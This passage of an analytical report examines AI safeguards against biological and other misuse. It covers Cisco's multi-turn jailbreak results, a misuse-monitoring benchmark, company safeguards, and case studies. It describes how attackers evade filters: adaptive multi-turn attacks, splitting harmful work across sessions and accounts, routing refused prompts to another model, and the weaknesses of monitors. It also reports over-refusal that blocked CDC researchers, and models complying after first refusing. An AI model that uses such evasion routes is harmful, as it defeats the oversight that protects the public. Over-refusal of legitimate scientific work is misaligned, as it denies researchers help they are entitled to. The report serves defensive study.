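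If so, 11.16% is the chance that one attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 works. Someone who tried all five strategies would do better. The share of goals reached at least once could range from about 11%, if the successes were concentrated on a few goals, to about 54%, if they were spread across many. The published figures don't show where in that range the share falls, although it is the number that matters most for a determined attacker.

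Attempts at the same goal probably tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the results less precise than those from 466 independent attacks. The margin of error on GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% would be about four percentage points if all the attacks were independent, and about nine if they were equivalent to only 97 independent attacks. The rise from 2.74% is far too large for either margin to explain.

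The judging is a more serious source of uncertainty. Conley and Chang used the success labels in Cisco's dataset without rechecking them, and they leave the mix of automated and human review outside the scope of their study. In 2025, Cisco had used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model then more than two years old, both to write the attacks and to judge the replies. Cisco warned that the results might include false positives and false negatives.

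If Cisco used the same model again in 2026, its measured success rate could be too low, because a weak attacker would miss opportunities that a skilled person would find, or too high, because a weak judge might count harmless replies as harmful. A success in Cisco's test doesn't mean the reply was correct or useful.

### Reasoning on and off

Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice because Conley and Chang tested it with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it replies. Attacks in conversation succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on, a difference of 44.83 points, compared with about ten points for single prompts.

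This is the study's best-controlled comparison, because the model, prompt banks and test software stayed the same. It also compares conversations with conversations, which avoids the problem of different goals. The individual conversations would still have differed, because the attacker adapts to each reply.

The researchers describe the lower rate as "associated with" reasoning and did not test why it occurred. Perhaps the model uses the extra steps to consider where the conversation is heading. A result from one model isn't enough to conclude that reasoning helps in general, and even with reasoning on, Grok had the third-highest rate of the 15 models.

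A developer might turn reasoning off to save time or money without knowing that this could, whatever the cause, double the success rate of attacks. Conley and Chang want companies to publish how such settings affect safety, which seems reasonable given the size of this effect.

### Models without the product around them

Conley and Chang tried to test the models alone, without the system messages, filters and other software that a finished product adds. They may not have fully succeeded, because some cloud providers have built-in filters that customers can't switch off, as Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note when introducing Cisco's public leaderboard of similar tests. A low score could therefore reflect blocking by a provider's filters as well as the model's own refusals, and filters may explain some of the differences between companies.

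Because the tests left out filters, an attack that succeeds against a model alone might fail against the finished product. This matters especially for biology, since nearly all the refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on BioSecBench-Function were blocks by the provider.

Cisco concludes that none of the 15 models is safe against an attacker who keeps adapting, and that protection has to move outside the model. The first claim is fair, but the test was designed to exclude the model providers' own filters, so it can't show whether customers need to buy more protection on top of them.

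### The Wall Street Journal's report

Cisco researchers also obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The Wall Street Journal included the finding in an investigation of chatbots and biological weapons published on 25 July 2026. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research and co-wrote the May report, said that no company can completely protect a model from a user who is persistent enough.

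The Next Web's headline adds that "attack success rates hit 88%", which readers could easily mistake for the success rate of questions about biological weapons. It is almost certainly the general figure from May. The article gives a range of 8% to 88% for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and Conley and Chang found a range of 7.89% to 88.30% for the same number of models from the same five companies.

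The 88.30% rate is also for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, and Grok isn't one of the three chatbots in the biology finding. The median model's rate in May was 16.20%. A typical category in that test had five attacks, so one model's score on it could only be a multiple of 20%, which rules out 88.30%.

The biology finding shows that the safeguards on three leading chatbots can fail, but not how often. The Next Web doesn't give a success rate, the number of attempts, the chatbot versions or any check on whether the information was correct. "Within five turns" describes only the attempts that worked, so it would be equally true if half of all attempts had succeeded or one in 200.

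### Expert judgements of real conversations

The Journal's report also includes expert judgements of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, which were not part of Cisco's test. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users asked it about poisons and biological weapons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later read some of the conversations and judged some answers "dangerously accurate", in The Next Web's words. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) adds that the experts thought some answers could be used in a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI employees said even high school biology students could follow some of the instructions, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

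These conversations partly fill the gap left by Cisco's test, because they took place in a finished product with OpenAI's safeguards. A refusal rate can't be calculated from them without the number of similar requests that ChatGPT declined, and the experts read only some of the conversations that came to light. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. Many of them may therefore have had little to do with mass harm.

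An accurate answer also doesn't necessarily make anyone more dangerous. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models, and The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots add a new risk or just make existing information easier to find. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that language models didn't clearly help novices, though newer models might help more.

In April, before the Journal published its examples, The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) described more than a dozen worrying chatbot conversations that people had shared with the New York Times. According to the article, most experts still considered a major biological catastrophe unlikely. Like the ChatGPT conversations, these are selected cases, so they can show that chatbots fail but not how often.

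### How the companies responded

OpenAI's fullest reply appears in *ChatGPT и создание биологического оружия*, a Russian-language account on a Ukrainian news site. The company said it trains its models to reject harmful requests, puts each new version through several layers of safety evaluation, and can pass users' details to law enforcement when there is a real danger. It banned the users but did not report them to the authorities, and US law did not require it to. OpenAI may have judged that none of them posed a real danger, but neither The Decoder nor CybersecAsia explains how it decided not to report them.

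The reports also describe disagreement within OpenAI about how dangerous its models were. By 2024, internal tests had shown that extended questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance from ChatGPT. The Next Web states that OpenAI rated GPT-5 and the GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical risk and added safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after its release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because frequent refusals would obstruct health researchers.

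Anthropic's safeguards blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using Claude to work with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak, The Next Web reports. The article doesn't specify whether the model or a filter stopped them. The harm from this over-refusal is more obvious than that of a lower benchmark score, since delays matter in an outbreak. The Next Web, The Decoder and CybersecAsia include no reply from Anthropic or Google to Cisco's biology finding.

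Preventing misuse conflicts with helping scientists, and The Next Web calls the balance "structural, not solvable", but companies can reduce the conflict, as the quick fall in Claude Opus 5.5's over-refusals on BioTIER showed. They can also give verified researchers more access than the public, as BioTIER's makers recommend for dual-use questions. The staff of a government disease agency should be among the easiest users to verify.

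## Safeguards that judge a series of requests

Even when no single message warrants refusal, a company can read whole conversations, keep a record for each account, ban users whose requests are dangerous in combination, and give verified researchers more access than everyone else. Most of this depends on a monitor, a second system that reads conversations and flags harmful ones. Researchers have begun to measure how many harmful conversations a monitor catches, how early it catches them, and how many innocent people it flags.

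### Scoring whether an alarm comes in time

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, which three Oxford researchers released in October 2026, scores when a monitor raises an alarm as well as whether it does. A test that counts an alarm anywhere in a conversation gives a monitor full credit even if the alarm comes after the agent has sent off stolen data.

Its 1,165 conversations about multi-step tasks build on DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. In 582 of them, the user spreads a harmful goal over three to thirteen requests, and the other 583 are ordinary tasks split up in the same way. The harmful tasks are adapted from AgentHarm and aren't specific to biology. DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side, so the Oxford team used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to write the agent's replies and invent the results of the agent's tool calls.

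Chen and colleagues marked the request at which each harmful goal becomes achievable. It is the last request in 479 of the 582 conversations. In DecomposedHarm, an alarm counts only if it comes at or before the marked request. In the surprise-party example, the marked request would be the message asking for an excuse to get Maya across town, because by then the user has everything else.

With only a deadline, a monitor gets credit for an alarm at the first message, when there may be nothing to object to. The deadline can also be too late, since agents often do something harmful several requests earlier. The Oxford team therefore added a starting point, the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself. An alarm is timely if it falls between that message and the action that completes the goal, typically a stretch of 10 messages.

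Where harm starts in a conversation is a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 5 chose the message where harm starts, and when a model from another company relabelled 40 of the conversations, it picked the same message in 27. The 1,164 harmful conversations include a longer version of each one, with unrelated requests mixed in. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164, and the team left those out of the timing scores.

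### How many the monitors caught

Each monitor gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the company chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The team allowed false alarms on up to 10% of ordinary conversations. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, four of the 17 configurations did as follows:

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, with no history | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
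| All the tasks together, with full history | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, with full history | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages extracted from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Monitors caught far more when they could see the history. All nine models tested both ways had a higher AUC when judging all the tasks together than when judging one message, which agrees with Brown and colleagues' 2025 results for a user-level monitor. Chen and colleagues had found the same advantage with DecomposedHarm, even when cheap models did the monitoring. They also found that unrelated requests made the harmful goal harder to recognise. In the Oxford test, such requests lowered the share caught by only one to five percentage points.

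The timing scores are less reliable than they look because the team used, for each column, whichever threshold gave the best result on the test conversations. The "caught" and "caught in time" scores can therefore come from different thresholds, whereas a company has to fix its threshold beforehand. When the team did that, the monitor that judged the latest action caught 21% in time, and the one that judged all the tasks together caught 4%. The monitor without history stayed at 33% and moved from third place to second among these four.

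Nearly all the mistimed alarms were early. The team read 21 of them and found that 18 were about preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email. The labelling rules count such an email as harm only once the agent sends it. For another two, the harm was probably labelled too late, and one alarm was baseless. An early alarm can still prevent harm in a conversation heading towards it, so the share of harmful conversations caught is a better guide to prevention than the timing scores. Those low scores matter more for how a company responds to an alarm, because someone reviewing an early one may see only a draft and have to guess what the agent would do next.

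False alarms are the bigger problem. When the team lowered the limit on false alarms from 10% to 2% of ordinary conversations, most of its basic monitors had no usable setting, because they gave the maximum score to more than 2% of those conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better, catching 55% of the harmful conversations and flagging none of about 130 ordinary ones with its threshold at the maximum. Its actual false-alarm rate could still be a little over 2%, because 130 conversations are too few to rule that out.

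Rereading the history also takes more computation. If a conversation has 30 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message processes 465 messages' worth of text, more than 15 times as much as a monitor that reads each message once. Small models can reduce the computation, and the full-history monitors still had an AUC of at least 0.90 with a two-billion-parameter model.

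These scores probably overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. One model wrote every reply, and the researchers caution that their results don't show how a monitor would perform against someone deliberately trying to evade it. The ordinary conversations also weren't a sample of legitimate dual-use biology, so a virologist might set off many more false alarms than were recorded in the test.

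### When the agent refuses

A monitor could do well on this benchmark just by reacting to alarming subjects. To test for this, the team copied the opening part of 548 harmful conversations and ended each copy with the agent refusing. In the most useful copies, the agent refuses just before what would have been its first harmful action. The agent does nothing harmful in these copies, so the team counts every alarm as false.

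With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary conversations, Gemma flagged 28% of the copies when it judged only the latest message, 47% when it judged the latest action with the full history, and 95% when it judged all the tasks together. When judging all the tasks together, it gave the refusal an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. Gemma apparently took a refusal made because the tasks looked like fraud as confirmation that the user wanted fraud.

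Whether that alarm is a mistake depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor is meant to stop harmful actions, the refusal has already stopped them and the alarm wastes a reviewer's time. But if a company wants to find users who are working towards something dangerous, a refused request is good evidence, especially since some models in BLINDSPOT complied after first refusing. The user in these copies did ask for the harmful steps. It would make sense to leave the conversation alone and add the refusal to the account's record.

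### Ten harmful users in a million

Even an accurate monitor flags mostly innocent people when harmful users are rare. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 10 users in a million are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- harmful users flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- innocent users flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in 1,100 flagged users is harmful. This is not visible in a benchmark where half of the conversations are harmful. On 582 harmful and 583 ordinary conversations, the monitor would raise about 524 correct alarms and six false ones. With the 10% false-alarm rate that the Oxford team allowed, it would flag about 100,000 innocent people to find the same nine harmful users.

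A second check could greatly reduce the number of innocent users flagged. Suppose a slower, more careful system reviews the flagged users, again catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag about eight harmful users and 100 innocent ones, few enough for people to review by hand. This assumes the two systems make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a legitimate toxin researcher could easily set off both.

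False alarms also build up over time. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of conversations at random, someone who has 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A company that investigated customers after a single flag would eventually investigate most of its regular customers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do beyond refusal

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar two-stage system. A fast classifier checks whether messages concern biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes the relevant ones to a slower model trained on OpenAI's list of threats, which decides whether to block the response. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the answering model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate check runs.

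OpenAI expects the main danger in biology to come from persistent probing rather than from one answer getting past one safeguard, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Such an attacker resembles the "inferential adversary" that Glukhov and colleagues described. For cybersecurity, OpenAI explicitly considers users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

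Accounts that reach a set level of risk get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, limit its access to biology or cybersecurity features, or ban it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company can make Astra itself refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high-risk. This graded response helps with the base-rate problem because a person flagged by mistake may lose some borderline answers but keep their account.

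OpenAI also has a programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, which lets organisations get riskier dual-use answers if they pass checks on their institution and intended use. OpenAI still monitors these organisations and blocks the most dangerous requests. Anthropic has come to favour trusted-user programmes too. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that they are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities, because a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent.

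The published scores for these safeguards mostly come from tests that use single messages. When SecureBio ran BioTIER, a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the dangerous prompts, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. On OpenAI's own adversarial prompts, Astra without the production filters refused 98.2% of the most severe biology requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. That gap exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat its earlier models.

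OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns. A model passes only if it resists all of a given number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, but its description of the test doesn't include the subjects covered or a rate for biology.

Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing, although it gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Those tests cover Anthropic's usage policy in general. Neither company's result shows how often a model that refuses to help with biology keeps refusing through a long conversation.

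### Five cases of biological research

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

| Subject | What the biology filter did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests | The operator returned within days of a ban |
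| Avian influenza | Kept the work on weaker models | The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Did not block the work | Claude drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules | Allowed most of the work | The researcher built a system for designing new molecules |
| Toxins | Allowed most of the work | Claude helped write the project's progress reports |

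The chikungunya case shows that an investigation can uncover more than a filter does. In May 2026 the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. The combination of this goal and the planned location, a military research institute, led Anthropic to investigate. The investigation found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had also arranged for another company's model to answer prompts that Claude would refuse.

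Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and the other AI companies affected. The research continued anyway, and Claude later gave editorial help with some of its results. The filter had worked on every original request, but it protected only Anthropic's model.

In the influenza case, detection took weeks. The researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and used Claude to plan experiments and analyse data. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, because the filter on its stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology. The estimate is the company's own, but it is plausible given how old those models are.

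Intent is unclear in all five cases. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. The orthopoxvirus project was meant to weaken a virus, and the venom project was meant to find painkillers. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports, which might have been concealment or ordinary confidentiality in a state research programme.

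Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions. It is much easier to establish that someone is using a service from a prohibited country than that they want to build a weapon. But the same project might have continued if it had been run from a permitted country.

Anthropic then reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Even though this group was selected for suspicion, most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science.

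Anthropic chose these cases as notable and withheld the names of the people and institutions, so outsiders can't check its account. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, goes further than the evidence. Anthropic itself says the cases don't show an imminent threat, and its filter let much of the work through.

All five were long projects made up largely of normal scientific work, and their purpose could be good or bad. Anthropic does not describe any of them as a forbidden question that someone had divided into harmless ones. Even a monitor that connected every message perfectly would have had to decide how to treat a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher with the same plan.

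### Work divided between sessions

The clearest real examples of users splitting up harmful work involve malware and conventional weapons. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who built malicious software and fake login pages to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine in ten of this user's openly malicious requests, which is close to the refusal rates for whole tasks in DecompBench. The safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller sessions, so the size of the drop is unknown.

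A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all of them. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. It had also built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the ban could stop further help but could not take back the help already given.

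The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and linked to a suspected state-sponsored group followed a similar pattern. Anthropic disrupted it after the attacks had begun. By September 2026, the company had seen the same method used by every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

Intent was easier to judge in the espionage case than in the biology ones. Breaking into a network without permission is wrong whatever the reason, and a record of the agent's actions can show that it happened. A grant application to study a virus contains no comparable evidence of wrongdoing. A company that becomes good at catching hackers from their activity may therefore still be poor at recognising a dangerous biology project.

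### Privacy, other providers and open models

A company can judge a series of requests only if it keeps a record of them. Some business customers have agreements under which an AI company stores nothing, often for good reasons such as protecting medical or legal information. The chikungunya platform used such a service, which hid the content of its users' requests. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining some data, along with information about users' accounts and institutions. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users of Claude Fable 5 have to accept 30 days of retention.

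Most of the people who lose privacy to monitoring are innocent. In the invented example, about 10,000 innocent users come under suspicion for every nine harmful ones, and someone may then read their private conversations. The Oxford team calls a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warns that its scores don't show that the monitors are ready for real traffic. Vetted access seems fairer on privacy, because the people who give up the most asked for riskier answers and get them in return. But it assumes that the vetting works, and the researchers in the chikungunya case had genuine institutions behind them.

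Records are also less informative when an account doesn't correspond to one person. The account in the orthopoxvirus case carried messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history would have looked like a mix of unrelated projects. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. This works only if the business cooperates, and a reseller that wants to hide its customers has no reason to. When one person uses several accounts, each account shows only some of that person's requests.

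No company can see what its users ask a competitor. In several of these cases, Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies, which helps with known offenders but happens only after the misuse. Sharing earlier would mean exchanging information about people who are only suspected, and nearly all of them would be innocent if the base rates are similar to those in the example.

Developers can't monitor open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because there is no account to review or ban. Monitoring a leading model, like having it refuse, withholds its help only until other models catch up. Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but they are also best able to use several providers or wait for a good enough open model.
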